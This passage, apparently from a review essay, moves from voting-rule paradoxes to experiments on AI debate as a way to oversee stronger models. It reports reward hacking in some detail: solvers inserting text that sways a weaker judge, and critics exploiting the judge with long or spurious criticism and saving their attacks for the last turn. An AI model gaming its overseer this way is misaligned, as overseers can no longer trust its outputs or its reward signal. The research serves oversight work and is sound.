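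The paradoxes are a poor reason to prefer plurality voting. On the Burlington ballots, plurality would have elected Wright, who lost head to head to both of the others. In Alaska it would have elected Peltola, as instant runoff did. People might have voted differently under plurality, but Eggers and Nowacki's evidence suggests they would have had stronger reasons to vote dishonestly.

The critics have a better case if the alternative is a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, such as Ranked Pairs or the Schulze method. Either would have elected Begich and Montroll. But *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* reports no known use of them in political elections. Their advantage therefore rests on proofs and on recounts of ballots cast under another rule, and nobody knows how parties and voters would adapt to them.

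Reformers also hope that candidates will seek second choices from their rivals' supporters and become less divisive. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) found in computer simulations that instant runoff gave candidates more incentive to appeal widely than plurality did. Candidates under instant runoff still gained far more by appealing to their own base than to opponents, and Condorcet methods gave more balanced incentives. The simulations measure what would benefit a candidate, which is weaker evidence than an observed change in how real candidates campaign.

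Voting theory cannot settle some of the arguments that decide whether a reform survives, such as whether a ranked ballot will raise turnout or whether people will trust a result that takes several rounds to calculate. Palin called Alaska's system "convoluted", and a voter can reasonably feel that way about a rule with excellent formal properties. Trust can also depend on how well officials run the election. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, officials at first processed the ballots incorrectly, an administrative error that could happen under any rule.

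Theory does have something to contribute on the ease of counting. Suppose two precincts have 100 voters each:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precinct | 39 | 31 | 30 | Centre, after Right's votes transfer |
| Second precinct | 30 | 31 | 39 | Centre, after Left's votes transfer |
| Both together | 69 | 62 | 69 | Left or Right, because Centre goes out first |

Under instant runoff voting, a candidate can win every precinct and lose the combined election. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) finds that three-candidate elections are highly susceptible to this. Officials therefore cannot determine the overall winner by adding up precinct winners, or even precinct totals from each round. They need the rankings from every precinct before they can safely eliminate anyone, which may delay the result. Under plurality or approval voting, each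 precinct can report one total per candidate. Judging how much a delay damages public confidence requires surveys and experience.

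## Experiments on whether debate helps judges

The debate theorems describe debaters who play their best strategies before a judge who applies the rules correctly. Several research teams have studied the more basic question of whether a real judge gets more answers right after hearing both sides. They tell people or existing AI models to argue for opposite answers, then compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy under a simpler arrangement. Nobody trains the debaters to win, so these experiments are mainly evidence about the judge.

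### Hidden texts and fair comparisons

The earliest experiments used reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by hiding the story from the judge. They hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Judges were right significantly more often with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

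Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters in 2024. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reports that judges in these tests got better at finding the truth as debaters got better at winning.

When the story is hidden from the judge, a debater can quote the decisive sentence, and the judge may not have to follow any difficult reasoning. Someone overseeing an advanced AI system may see the whole problem but be unable to solve it. Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested cases like this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), where weaker AI models judged debates between stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and problems that combine text with images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

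The result also depends on the kind of consultancy used for comparison. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments with hidden stories, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it has chosen, which is called open consultancy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. A judge who scored 70% with debate would then do 20 points better than the trusting judge in the first kind of consultancy, but 5 points worse than the one in open consultancy.

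Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should consider using open consultancy as the baseline. They knew of no published experiment in which people overseeing a frontier model had done better than under open consultancy. In their preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, surgery or the invented language Lojban, and could consult GPT-3.5. Half also read an AI-written case for each of the two possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

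| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People consulting the model | 69% |
| People consulting the model who also read both cases | 73% |

The experiment tested whether arguments for both answers help people notice when a model is wrong. Neither group beat the model, so one short argument per side did not help enough. The result does not show whether longer debates would help more.

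Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people sent fewer messages when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy can outperform both the person and the model without anyone checking an argument, but it offers no protection once the model knows more than the person about everything.

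### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The judges in the 2023 experiment had no strong opinions about the stories. In other settings, judges often have strong opinions about the subject being debated, and those opinions may be wrong. Rahman and others addressed this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) with debates about COVID-19 and climate change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects so that about half of their participants would start with the right general belief and half with the wrong one.

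The experiment used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research than that it limited an existing market. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each gave three speeches of up to 100 words.

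The 507 participants were divided among five versions. The p-values, which are adjusted for the number of tests, give the probability of a change at least this large if the arguments had no effect.

| Version | Correct before | Correct after the arguments | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 (compared with guessing) |
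| Debate, before a discussion with other participants | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Only the first gain is statistically significant, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in that version, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. This group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and ignoring the debate and guessing would be expected to produce just over half of its improvement. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy is small enough that groups of this size would differ by that much about a quarter of the time by chance.

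The other groups strengthen the case for debate. Across the three versions that asked the same question before and after a debate, the accuracy of about 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That is clearly better than guessing, so debate probably helps people with questions like these, by about ten percentage points. The evidence that it helps more than consultancy is weaker, because only about 80 people took part in the consultancy version.

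Discussing the debate with other participants afterwards barely changed judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues recounted the data as group votes, with more weight for confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of those analysed. A developer could therefore improve the training signal by discarding hesitant verdicts, but would have to pay for many judgements and use few of them.

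This experiment tests the assumption that a judge can recognize the better argument even when it contradicts what the judge already believes. Because the experimenters chose the false statements in advance, it can't show whether judges would resist a debater who searched for the falsehoods they were most likely to accept.

Liu and colleagues tested the same assumption in their study of rhetorical tricks in detective-story debates. Judges were right 63% of the time in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% in the two where the accuser spoke second. Each story kept the same order throughout, so the judges may just have found one pair of mysteries easier. If the order of speakers did cause a gap that large, it would be a serious problem for any debate with a fixed order.

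The two accuracy figures average about 52%, which is close to guessing between two suspects. The study had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped. Looking for physical evidence or tricks might help judges. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Neither comparison shows that training judges to do this would work, because the people who did it may have been better judges to begin with.

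### Debaters who are not trying to win

In the theorems, an honest debater has to beat the best possible dishonest one, but a model that nobody has trained to debate may be a poor liar. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which people with no programming experience had to judge what a piece of code would output. The team dropped it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Carro and colleagues anticipated a similar problem, that two debaters might defend the same position in different words because developers train models to be truthful. They therefore instructed each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that matched its assigned side.

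Using untrained debaters can bias the results either way. An untrained debater may defend a false answer half-heartedly, which makes debate look more reliable than it would be against a system trained to win. An untrained honest debater may also miss flaws that a trained one would find, which makes debate look less useful.

The experiments also reveal little about obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. A debater limited to 300 words has no room to build one. Irving has commented that experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem. The experiments also use free-form debate, in which debaters write ordinary speeches instead of following the strict protocols that many of the theorems require. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this form.

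The choice of questions is another limitation. To score a judge, researchers need questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily check. Even suitable test questions are hard to find. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, abandoned several collections because too many of the supplied answers were wrong, and others because their models already answered nearly every question correctly. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, which no expert in the relevant fields verified.

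### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. Three of the results show how much these varied:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are about equally strong statistically but point in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence about AI judges in general. The experiments produced more than 75,000 verdicts, but all on the same 100 pairs of statements. The larger models could also give most of the right answers without debate, so debate could add little.

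To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold the wrong general belief. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures may partly measure how closely each model follows instructions, since the prompt told judges both to adopt a perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

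Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Elasky and colleagues studied a form of debate closer to how a developer might grade answers in training. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Both can then add rebuttals. A weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks, 120 visual logic puzzles and about 740 difficult mathematics problems, which were added later.

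They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. A judge who approved everything would have an accuracy of 60.8% if 60.8% of the solutions were correct, but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in percent, depending on what it saw:

| Problems | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
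|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
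| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate clearly beat open consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the larger Qwen models on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. In the last of these, the judge did just as well with the solution alone. Hearing the proposer defend its solution had made the judge less accurate, and debate only reversed that decline. Full debate beat showing the judge only the solution by 5 to 19 points in four rows, and made little difference or did harm in the others.

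The size of the gain also depends on the instructions to the judge. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen models, though it remained statistically significant.

On code and logic, where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that this rate was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions under both. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

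The rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the pairings that benefited on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, extra turns allow a judge to settle harder questions. Extra turns may be unnecessary for problems that one good criticism can settle, or untrained debaters may not know how to use them.

Someone who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial, because the critic could side with the proposer and neither model was competing for a reward. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can check a flaw more easily once someone has pointed it out, not whether competition would make the critic point out flaws honestly. The commenter also worried that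 macro-F1 might favour debate, but accuracy rose too, by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five rows where debate beat consultancy.

### The gap between critic and judge

For the code and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic classified solutions with how well the judge did when it saw only the solution. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge with gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better with the smaller Qwen models. In the three pairings where debate worked, the critic was clearly better, and the judge's score after seeing the criticism came within three points of the critic's.

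Pairings benefited from debate when the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. Whether the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict the benefit, since every critic was, both where debate worked and where it failed.

The judge also has to use the criticism properly. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or merely summarized what the other models had written. They give these rates of checking among verdicts that were correct:

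| Proposer and critic / judge | Did debate help? | Checked under consultancy | Checked under debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | yes | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | yes | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | yes | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | no | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | no | 67% | 53% |

These rates may give too favorable a picture because they leave out wrong verdicts. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which could explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often just endorsing the critic's opinion. If so, the critic is doing the overseeing, and the judge's verdict is only as trustworthy as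 that of the critic, a model just as capable as the one under supervision.

Five pairings provide at most suggestive evidence that the gap between critic and judge matters. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is impossible to tell which one was responsible. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* supports that possibility, since judges in its debates on factual questions did better as their general ability rose. Every critic and judge came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

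A large gap in ability between judge and debaters might not be enough for debate to help, either. Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debaters were the same model. Debate may work best when the judge needs help but can still check the debaters' arguments. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study don't fit this pattern easily, because they presumably knew much less than the debaters and still benefited.

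Before relying on debate, a developer can test a particular critic and judge by scoring each separately on problems with known answers, then checking what the judge does when the critic is wrong. The theorems can't supply these measurements, because they assume the judge and debaters have certain abilities. The test only works on tasks that someone can already grade. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with research plans and experimental designs, but to test it on those, a developer would first need a reliable way to tell whether the critic was right.

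## Experiments that train AI systems to debate

The debate theorems describe what happens when both sides play their best strategies. A model would have to learn those strategies through training, so training debaters tests the theorems' practical value more directly than asking untrained models to argue. Training is also a harder test of the judge, because it reinforces any argument that wins, including one that wins because the judge made a mistake. An untrained debater finds the judge's weaknesses only by chance.

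The measure of success also changes. Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, a developer would keep only the first debater's opening answer and discard the rest of the debate. The main question is therefore whether training improves those answers, and a more accurate judge is useful mainly for improving them.

### Training debaters to persuade

An attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to match human verdicts, could see only verified quotations from the stories.

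The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated against copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had learned only from transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to defend assigned answers. After this training, the judge sided with the consultant about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

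After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while the consultant quoted fewer. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with a different judge, GPT-4o, but this was much less true of the consultants, which had apparently learned what swayed the original judge in particular.

There was little sign that debaters helped by refuting each other. These figures are averages over all stages of training:

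| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The judge got most of the benefit of debate from reading the two consultants' arguments side by side, even though neither consultant had seen the other's. Verdicts were also just as accurate after one round of debate, in which nobody could reply, as after two. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing the case for both answers. In the theorems, an opponent helps by exposing a flaw, and this experiment provides little evidence that the debaters learned to do that.

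### Google DeepMind's solver and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published stronger evidence that debate can improve training. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

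In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In debate, the judge also saw a short critique by Bob, another copy of the same model. Alice and Bob could both reason privately before writing. About half of each training batch trained the model as Alice, and the other half trained it as Bob. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice with rewards based on the true answers, which shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

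| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that the estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

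The more important difference appeared after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed close to its peak. Someone with the true answers could stop training the baseline at its best point, but a developer who relies on an AI judge usually doesn't have those answers and can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

To measure reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

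correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For illustration, suppose that 70 out of 100 solutions are correct:

| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Correlation |
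|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exploits the judge | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alice exploits the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Bob exploits the judge | 21 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The baseline moved from the first situation towards the second. Alice learned to add text that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. By 30% of the way through training, one such trick appeared in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop the same tricks, although Alice still took shortcuts in its reasoning.

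This is good evidence for the central idea behind debate, that an opponent can keep a solver from exploiting the reward. But part of the difference may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, by a factor of four to keep the two-player training stable. Only half of each batch trained Alice, so a solver in debate also had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. This could explain some of the delay in hacking, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

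Other ways of helping the judge failed. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once and asked which was better, but the model learned to exploit this even faster than in the baseline. Making Alice write short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline. A critic has an advantage over both methods because it can respond to whatever Alice has learned to do.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge lost accuracy more slowly with debate than without, and more slowly still when Alice could reply to Bob. That extra turn brought Alice's accuracy close to what it was with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary experiments with the normal judge. These results fit the theorems' general claim that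 more turns can make up for a weaker judge, although the debaters were not very honest. Bob often made false claims about Alice's work, and Alice responded with more forceful rhetoric.

### How the critic came to exploit the judge

Debate worked in these experiments only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques became much longer, and Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues report that the accuracy of Alice's solutions then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although Bob became more aggressive at 150. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

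The 2018 theorem helps explain why the critic had the advantage. It requires Alice to find a solution that the judge accepts whatever critique Bob gives, which is reasonable if the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge does make mistakes, Bob can read Alice's solution and look for any critique that makes the judge wrongly reject it. Alice can also look for a solution that the judge wrongly accepts, but the judge has to accept it whatever critique Bob gives. Because Bob speaks last, he can correct mistakes that favour Alice, but nobody can correct mistakes that favour him. A word limit reduces this advantage by giving Bob fewer critiques to choose from.

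The theorem did not predict this problem because it assumes a judge who makes no errors. It also describes a slightly different game. In the original proposal, each debater gives its own answer, so Bob can agree with Alice when Alice is right. In the game that Kenton and colleagues used for training, Bob's reward is always 1 minus Alice's. Suppose Alice is right, and the judge wrongly rejects the solution 5% of the time if Bob agrees with it but 20% of the time if Bob attacks it. Bob then earns 0.05 on average if he is honest and 0.20 if he tries to mislead the judge.

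Changing Bob's instructions did not change this. Bob's usual prompt included instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training Bob often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Bob behaved the same way with a different prompt that included instructions to argue against Alice. Some of Bob's criticism was useful, such as pointing out steps Alice had skipped, and some was quibbling about the wording of the problem.

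The incentives also overcame instructions to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test. A system that had learned dishonest habits in earlier training might not abandon them so easily.

Kenton and colleagues don't object to Bob lying, because his job is to challenge Alice's solution as hard as possible and nobody will use his critiques after training. They see the critic's advantage as partly a good thing, since it forces Alice to be especially convincing. But they argue that rewarding a model for getting around its users' intentions could teach it more generally that the ends justify the means. The same concern applies to rewarding Bob for misleading the judge, because Alice and Bob share weights. Their accuracy measurements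 don't show whether the model became less honest in other situations.

A word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Explaining errors was already harder than necessary because the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer. Even if Bob finds a faulty step, the answer might still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. In the protocols with proofs, showing that one step is false is usually enough to win.

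### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw more judge hacking. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that experiment, the solver became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticism. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and worked on the harder problems in a standard mathematics collection. In the main comparison, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

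Every version of training improved the solver's accuracy. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the solver without a critic, but not as well as training with the true answers. In the four-turn version, however, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn almost everything in strong language. It had also learned to sound agreeable at first and save its attack for the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

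The illustrative table of judge errors shows how answers can keep improving under these conditions. Wells and colleagues had the solver attempt each problem eight times and rewarded each attempt according to how it compared with the average. What matters is therefore how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones:

| Situation | Acceptance rate, correct | Acceptance rate, wrong | Difference |
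|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exploits the judge | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| The solver exploits the judge | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| The critic exploits the judge | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

In the last row, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions, though less strongly. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the difference would be zero and the solver would have nothing to learn from. That may be what happened when Kenton and colleagues let Bob write at any length.

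A developer who cares only about the solver's answers might therefore tolerate some hacking by the critic. This is risky because, without known correct answers, it is hard to tell whether the judge is too strict or can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment provides only tentative evidence that debate helps. The published comparison used one random seed, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. When they used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, the different kinds of training gave similar results, probably because that judge could assess almost all the solutions correctly from the start. The critic behaved the same way with this stronger judge, but its tactics took longer to develop and had less effect.

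Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per turn. They suspect that the easy problems made this limit necessary, and they consider their own harder problems more realistic. These differences may explain why the two teams emphasize different results, but both teams found the problem with the critic when critics could write freely.

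Wells and colleagues suggest making both sides submit their final statements simultaneously, so that neither has the last word, or penalizing the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is baseless. Both ideas address the incentive more directly than a word limit does, but Wells and colleagues are unsure whether they would produce robust rules or just lead to subtler exploitation. Carro and colleagues take a similar view of the two experiments, calling debate a promising way to train models but exploitation of the judge an open problem.

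### Whether the critic needs training

The case for debate usually assumes that the two sides improve together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this assumption using best-of-N selection instead of training any models. This method imitates training by generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. The researchers could vary the selection for each side separately, which let them see which side's improvement mattered.

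For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. They then simulated drawing several responses at random from the pool and keeping the best. Drawing ten solutions instead of one raises the chance of getting the judge's favourite of the 50 from 2% to about 18%. The critic's best response is the one that most reduces the solution's score.

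A small invented example shows how a critic can help:

| Solution | Judge's score alone | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Without a critic, selection favours the wrong solution. With a critique chosen at random, the wrong solution scores 0.45 on average and the correct one 0.7, so selection favours the correct one. Choosing the most damaging critique lowers the wrong solution's score to 0.3 but doesn't change which solution wins.

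Arcadia Alignment's results were similar. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the best critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no clear difference. Replies improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. Giving the solver more room to think worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but better on the proofs.

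If these results apply to training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid the risk of teaching it to hack the judge. But in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic worked no better than the baseline, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

Both findings may be right. In best-of-N selection, the solver can only choose among solutions the original model would have written, and it can't carry a successful trick from one question to the next. Training lets it write new kinds of solutions and reuse tricks that worked. Kenton and colleagues found signs that tricks spread easily, since the model learned to please the judge on new problems more readily than it learned to solve them. Hacking came sooner when they trained on a fifth of the problems. Even with a critic assisting the judge, a solver with enough training may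 learn to get past both if neither changes.

Arcadia Alignment's experiment, with 28 questions, was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic, and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Its judge gave a score without reasoning first, and its debaters had no private space to think, so some critics raised several false objections before finding a real flaw. The researchers say critic training might help on harder questions or once a solver has learned to exploit an ordinary critic.

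### Where training settles

Training might also cycle without making progress, as Irving and colleagues warned in 2018. A steady win rate can't rule this out, because both sides might be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore had Alice and Bob each debate slightly earlier and later versions of the other.

Later versions of Bob did better than earlier ones against the same Alice until about 25% of the way through training, and later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and there was no clear sign of cycling. Alice's accuracy levelled off at about the same time. The comparisons covered only versions close together in training, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

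Even if training did settle, it may have found strategies that were only better than similar ones, rather than the equilibrium a theorem describes. Alice's accuracy also remained below the 77.3% achieved by training with true answers.

Another experiment suggests that the critic's lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give Bob clear feedback, or too reluctant to change its mind. This difficulty does not arise in the theorems, which assume that the judge always recognizes a valid demonstration.

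The success of this training does not confirm any particular theorem, because one solution followed by one free-form critique is much simpler than the protocols with strong guarantees. Mathematical solutions of this length may not need to be split into sub-claims, but longer and less verifiable work probably would. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate helps when there are no checkable answers.

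### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train AI systems to use prover-estimator debate, one of the more elaborate protocols. One player splits up a claim, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments.

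The questions were about long stories, and both players began as copies of the one-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 1B. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round and the prover in every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 updates. Neither made clear progress. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative.

Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and that the failure is "not merely due to insufficient scale". But they also list the small models and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. Their evidence supports this second explanation better, because the models could not yet do the basic tasks that the protocol requires. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little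 to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the whole story.

Guan and Hou found that the prover's behaviour had barely moved from that of the original model. They acknowledge that an untrained prover would probably have performed much the same. The prover's behaviour therefore can't show which strategies the incentives encourage, and it doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

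Their version also differs from the original in ways that matter:

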